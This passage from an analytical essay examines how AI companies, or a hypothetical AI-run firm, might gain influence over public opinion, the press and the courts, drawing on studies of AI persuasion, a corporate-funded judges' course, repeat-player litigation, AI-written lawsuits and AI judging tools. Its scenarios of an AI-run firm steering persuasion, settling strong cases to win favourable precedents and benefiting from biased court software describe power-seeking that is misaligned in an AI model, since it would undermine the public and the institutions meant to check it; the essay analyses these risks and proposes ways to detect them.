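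Competition also limits what AI persuasion can achieve. If two campaigns have equally good AI and reach the same voters, their efforts may largely cancel out, as advertisements for rival candidates often do. The advantage would then go to whoever reaches more people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would also gain some power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. On questions where all the suppliers share an interest, such as a tax on AI, switching chatbots might not give a user an opposing view.

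An AI-run firm that wanted to persuade the public would not necessarily need one of these suppliers. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from the year before. The firm could run such a model on its own computers, and so could a charity or trade union that opposed the firm. The firm's main difficulty would be finding people willing to talk to the model.

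### What capture of the press would look like

A company can own a news outlet without capturing it. Carpenter and Moss's test needs some adapting for the press because the press makes no policy. The public interest might be that readers learn about serious harm when reporters have good evidence of it. Anyone alleging capture would then have to show that coverage moved away from this standard and that the company caused the move.

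To test whether OpenAI's purchase of TBPN in April 2026 changed the programme's coverage, researchers could rate segments from before and after the sale without knowing their dates. They might find, for example, that 20 per cent of segments about OpenAI were critical before the sale and 8 per cent after it, while the treatment of Google and Anthropic stayed the same. OpenAI might have had a better year, so the researchers should also check a similar programme that OpenAI doesn't own. If that programme remained as critical of OpenAI as before, the purchase would be the most likely cause. A message from an executive asking the hosts to drop a guest would make the case much stronger. But hosts can also censor themselves without being asked, and then only the pattern in the coverage would reveal it.

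The same method would work for licensing deals, because publishers signed them at different times and some refused. It would also work for a chatbot if researchers had saved its answers from before a change.

Even a clear result would show only that a company had captured one outlet. To capture the press as a whole, it would have to keep a story out of nearly every outlet that might run it, as Montesinos tried to do in Peru. AI companies are far from being able to do this. OpenAI bought TBPN when, as Semafor observed, the story about AI had turned negative in many places outside Silicon Valley.

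Stories that no outlet ran would be the hardest evidence to find. They sometimes come out years later through court records or former employees. A researcher could then ask which newsrooms had known about a story, who was paying them at the time, and why they didn't run it.

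## Influence over judges and the use of AI in courts

Montesinos paid Peruvian judges in cash, but a company can also influence judges legally by paying for courses they attend. The best evidence comes from an economics course for US federal judges that ran from 1976 to 1998. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared how judges ruled before and after they took the course.

### Two weeks of economics by the beach

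Henry Manne, a law professor, founded the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive two-week course. Pro-business foundations and corporations funded much of it. Judges stayed at a beachside hotel at the course's expense and could bring their families. Manne recalled asking eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, in letters that discussed antitrust law at length, and all eleven paid. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

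Judges from both parties praised the course, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who leaned left. But George Priest, who also taught there, recalled that the liberal economists got harmless topics, and Samuelson usually talked about personal investments. Most of the judges *The Washington Post* interviewed said they hadn't known about the corporate sponsors and that the sponsorship wouldn't affect their rulings, according to The Intercept (2018).

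Judges who chose to take the economics course may have differed from those who didn't, so Ash and his co-authors compared only judges who took it at some point. Suppose two judges sit on the same court, and one takes the course in 1979 and the other in 1983. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so both should get similar cases in the years between. If only the first judge starts ruling against regulators more often, the course is a likely cause. The course admitted whoever applied first, and for years it had too few places, so the year a judge got in depended partly on luck.

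After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted against labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges sent convicted defendants to prison about 6 percentage points more often. The increase was smaller, and possibly zero, for drug crimes, which fits with Friedman having argued in his lectures for legalising drugs.

The result on regulators is less certain than the others. In the main analysis, votes against the agencies were already shifting in the three years before judges attended, so some judges may have signed up because their views were changing. This earlier shift disappears under some other reasonable methods, but Ash and colleagues cannot rule that explanation out. They had only about 100 cases on antitrust, the subject Manne had used to raise money, and found no clear effect. It is therefore uncertain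 whether the corporations' funding had the effect they wanted.

It is hard to call this bribery, because the judges had jobs for life and nobody offered them anything in return for a ruling. They seem to have been persuaded by the ideas, since the donors had no obvious interest in longer prison terms for burglars. Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges so well because respected academics taught it as a general way of thinking, whereas experienced judges would have seen through a sales pitch. The course may have made some of them better judges, since earlier research found that parties were less likely to appeal against antitrust decisions by judges with this kind of training.

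But the donors still chose which ideas to pay for. If trade unions had paid for an equally pleasant two-week course on the history of factory accidents, judges might have come away with different views. There is fairly good evidence that decisions shifted and that business money helped to shift them. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires evidence that the earlier rulings served the public better, which nobody has shown.

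An AI-run firm could pay for a course like Manne's without any staff, because the professors would do the persuading. But it would take years to reach many judges, since Manne's course took 14 years to reach 40 per cent of federal judges.

### Parties that go to court often

Companies can also influence the law through the cases they choose to fight. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided court users into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who have many similar cases. An injured tenant is usually a one-shotter, and an insurance company is usually a repeat player. Galanter restated the idea in *Afterword Explaining Litigation*.

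A repeat player can accept losing some cases if it does well overall. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* explains that such a player can quietly settle cases in which it expects a bad ruling and "play for rules", which means fighting for precedents that will help it later.

Suppose a company charges 100,000 customers a $50 fee each year that may be illegal, which brings in $5 million. Ten customers sue, and two have excellent cases. The company offers those two $20,000 each to settle, and they accept because they only wanted their money back. It then fights the eight weaker cases and wins a ruling that the fee is legal. It has spent $40,000 on settlements to protect $5 million a year, and the court never considered the best arguments against the fee.

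Later research has largely confirmed that repeat players do better, according to *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*. But much of it compares organisations with individuals, and organisations also tend to have more money and better lawyers, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from experience.

An AI-run firm could be very effective as a "repeat player", a party that is often involved in similar lawsuits. It could keep a record of every complaint, ruling and settlement, estimate the legal risk of each new case and draft a response within minutes. A human legal department might not study a $50 complaint, but an AI manager could study all of them and identify the few that pose a serious legal risk before those customers had found a lawyer.

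The customers can use AI too. A chatbot could tell a customer that the fee may be illegal and draft her complaint. If thousands of customers used the same legal service and let it keep track of their cases, it would become a repeat player on their side. The company could insist on keeping settlement amounts confidential, but it would have trouble hiding the rulings.

### Can a company attack with lawsuits?

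Yampolskiy imagined a company overwhelming its opponents with frivolous lawsuits. In American federal courts, people may represent themselves, but a company must appear through a licensed lawyer. That lawyer signs the filings, and can be fined by a judge or lose their licence for frivolous ones. An AI-run company that wanted to file 10,000 baseless lawsuits would have to find lawyers willing to take that risk.

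The evidence about floods of AI-written lawsuits mainly concerns lawsuits filed by individuals. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which a party has no lawyer | About 11 per cent | 16.8 per cent (2025) |
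| Number of such cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Entries in the court record per case in its first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Complaints that a detector flagged as containing AI text | 1 in 800 | 18 per cent (early 2026) |

Almost all of the growth came from people bringing lawsuits rather than defending against them. With nearly twice as many cases and 38 per cent more entries in each, the average court had about 2.6 times as many entries to handle. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everybody got access to it at once, so there was no comparison group. But the share had stayed near 11 per cent for two decades before rising, and the rise appeared in 44 of 50 states. It was concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and absent from patent and securities cases.

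State courts handle most American lawsuits and may have changed more than federal courts. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Detectors built for ordinary prose work poorly on legal boilerplate, so the researchers adjusted theirs, but the share is still an estimate.

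Some of these cases look a lot like the attack Yampolskiy described. Harrison Dupré, in *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts*, describes a Florida couple who owed their homeowners' association a few hundred dollars. They sued the association and used AI to help file as many as 12 documents in a day, accusing it and its lawyers of racketeering. One lawyer called the experience "draining". But the court dismissed the claims and barred the couple from refiling them, and they had paid about as much to file the lawsuit as they originally owed.

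Judges can also cut off a persistent filer. After a Minnesota man's handwritten complaint failed, he returned with an AI-written one and 50 further filings, and court staff had to process every page. Thubron recounts in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* that the judge dismissed the case and ordered that anything else he sent would be "shredded".

A company that wanted to destroy a smaller rival would do better to bring one plausible lawsuit than to flood a court with absurd ones. In 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross Intelligence, a small company building an AI tool for legal research. Ross closed early the following year and blamed the cost of the case. Four years later, in February 2025, a judge ruled largely for Thomson Reuters. The claim was evidently serious, but Ross would have closed even if the judge had rejected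 it.

### Invented cases and busy judges

AI tools often cite cases that don't exist. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports that the law professor Harry Surden counts at least 1,000 incidents of lawyers submitting invented citations in federal courts. In one criminal appeal, a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but made up quotations from them. The court reprimanded the lawyer, threw out the result and gave the defendant a new lawyer. A California bill would forbid lawyers from filing any citation they haven't personally checked, according to ComplexDiscovery.

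Requiring lawyers to check citations removes part of the advantage of cheap legal work. An AI system can write 100 briefs in an hour, but if each cites 20 cases and a lawyer needs three minutes to check each case, the checking takes 100 hours. An AI-run firm would still save money on drafting, but it could not file briefs faster than its lawyers could check the citations.

Courts have even less room to speed up, since only Congress can add federal judgeships. Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"* attributes that warning to Anand Shah, who says it will happen if courts can't manage the increase. They have kept up so far, since cases without lawyers in Shah and Levy's data take no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic.

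If cases took longer, this would help whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. A company that has collected an illegal fee, for example, keeps the money while a customer waits for a ruling, whether or not the company caused the delay.

### Who has gained so far?

More people are going to court without a lawyer, but few of them win. Levy told MLex that it is still "very, very, very rare" for them to do so (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. The complaints that looked AI-written also cited more law, and more of them came from people who seemed to be suing for the first time. AI may have helped people file weak cases that they would once have given up on, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't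 mean that AI made the cases worse.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reads Shah and Levy's figures more hopefully, as a hint that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer. Immigrants in Vermont may be an example. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that lawsuits filed there without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100, nearly all from people asking the court to make the immigration agency decide their long-delayed applications. Online guides recommended drafting the papers with a free chatbot and filing in Vermont because its court had a reputation for speed. These people wanted a decision on their applications, so they didn't need to win in the usual sense.

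Companies have mostly been the targets of AI-generated litigation. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that mortgage firms face a wave of lawsuits full of false citations and discredited arguments. Lawyers told Futurism that answering large numbers of AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. If 1,000 people each paid the $405 federal filing fee to sue a company, and the company spent $10,000 on each case, they would spend $405,000 in total and the company would spend $10 million.

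A company could use AI to cut the cost of answering AI-assisted suits from people without lawyers. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, defence lawyers advise companies to assess every such claim early and in the same way, and an AI manager could do this well. Lawyers also seem to be using AI, since the number of docket entries in cases where both sides have lawyers has risen by 23 per cent. There is no good evidence yet that cheap legal work has helped companies more than the people who sue them.

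### AI that helps to decide cases

A company might be able to influence rulings through the software judges use, without influencing the judges themselves. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that resolves disputes outside the courts, began offering an AI arbitrator. It handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The system learned from more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes final (Bloomberg Law, *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool*, 2025). By March 2026 it had not issued any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

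Public courts are also experimenting with AI. Los Angeles County Superior Court has a pilot agreement with Learned Hand, a private legal AI company, according to Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads*. The Pulitzer Center describes a contract at the same court that covers requests to exclude evidence from criminal trials and requests from convicted people for another chance at freedom. A spokesperson said the court was months, if not years, from using such a tool. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and the county's district attorney objected to choosing such important motions.

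AI models and human judges can decide the same case differently. In the 2025 paper *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the conviction. The judges were swayed by sympathy for the defendant and hardly by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and gave sympathy little weight, much like the law students who had taken part in the same experiment.

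This result comes from one artificial case and one model that is now old. If the pattern holds more widely, AI judges would suit an AI-run firm. A company with no people in it would struggle to win sympathy, but if it had spent years settling its weak cases and fighting its strong ones, many of the precedents would favour it. A judge who followed precedent strictly would then rule for it more often than one swayed by sympathy.

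The firm could also use AI to rehearse its arguments. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, used AI to prepare for a Supreme Court hearing and said it had predicted one justice's question "almost verbatim", according to Lawfare. If a court used a model that anyone could rent, a company could test 1,000 versions of its argument on that model and file the one that won most often. Its opponent could do the same for the price of the computing. A court could make rehearsal less useful by keeping its instructions to the model secret, but that would also prevent the public from checking them.

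### When the supplier has a case

American judges must normally step aside from a case if they own shares in one of the parties. It is less clear what should happen if one of the parties supplied the judge's software. Suppose a court uses a research tool built on an OpenAI model, and a newspaper is suing OpenAI in that court. The tool could list the precedents that favour OpenAI first, either by design or through an accident of training. Because the cases would be real and accurately summarised, the judge might never notice that their order favoured OpenAI.

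A small bias in an AI tool could matter a great deal if courts used the tool in many cases. A tool that helped with 50,000 decisions a year and changed 1 per cent of them would change 500 decisions.

Human review would catch some of this, but a reviewer who sees only a finished draft is more likely to notice a false statement than a missing argument. A court could test the tool for bias by running 1,000 old cases through it twice, swapping the names of the parties the second time. The court could also refuse to use a company's model in that company's own cases, which would be easy as long as several suppliers competed.

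A company that supplies AI to courts may also have a stake in a case without being a party to it. If it sells AI to insurers too, it would want to keep them as customers. Arbitration already has a similar problem. Companies often write the contract that names the arbitration provider, so the provider has a reason to keep them happy, whether people or AI systems decide the cases.

### AI companies in court

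AI companies have used lawsuits to fight state laws, with mixed results. Colorado rewrote its AI law after xAI sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes. One of the challengers was X, which xAI had bought that March. xAI also challenged a California law that makes AI developers publish information about their training data, but in March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

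OpenAI has also used a lawsuit against its critics. In 2025, while defending itself against a case brought by Musk, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which was campaigning for a Californian AI safety bill. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk in the case and that the company wanted to know whether he was funding his supporters.

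That was a fair question to ask Encode, but messages about a state bill seem largely unrelated to it. The head of another group, the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover it after it received its subpoena. Sending a demand like this costs a large company very little, but answering it can take a small charity weeks. The Californian bill became law anyway that September, so if OpenAI meant to weaken the campaign, it failed.

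AI companies have lost large sums in court as well. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 titles. A judge gave the deal preliminary approval that month. The settlement was 75 times as much as Anthropic later gave to Public First Action.

The settlement also fits Galanter's theory. The judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work in the worst cases, so a trial could in theory have cost Anthropic over $70 billion. The company avoided that risk by paying the authors to settle, and it kept the favourable part of the ruling. It can cite that part in future cases, although other judges don't have to follow it.

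### Could anyone prove that a court was captured?

None of these lawsuits meets the test for capture. The deepfake case satisfies two of the three conditions, because a company challenged a rule and the judge struck it down. But the judge relied on a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the result had an ordinary legal explanation. Copyright law is still unsettled, and a court that served the AI industry is unlikely to have left Anthropic owing $1.5 billion.

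Carpenter's standard for the public interest is a statute that the courts have upheld. This standard also doesn't work for judging whether a company has captured the courts, because captured courts would strike down the statutes that got in its way. An accuser would need a standard that doesn't depend on the judges under suspicion.

Courts could use random assignment to test whether an AI tool favors companies. Ash and his co-authors could measure the effect of Manne's course because similar cases went to judges who had taken it and judges who hadn't yet. A court adopting such a tool could make the same comparison by giving it to judges in a random half of its cases for the first year. If companies won noticeably more often in that half, the court would have to find out why before it gave judges the tool in every case.
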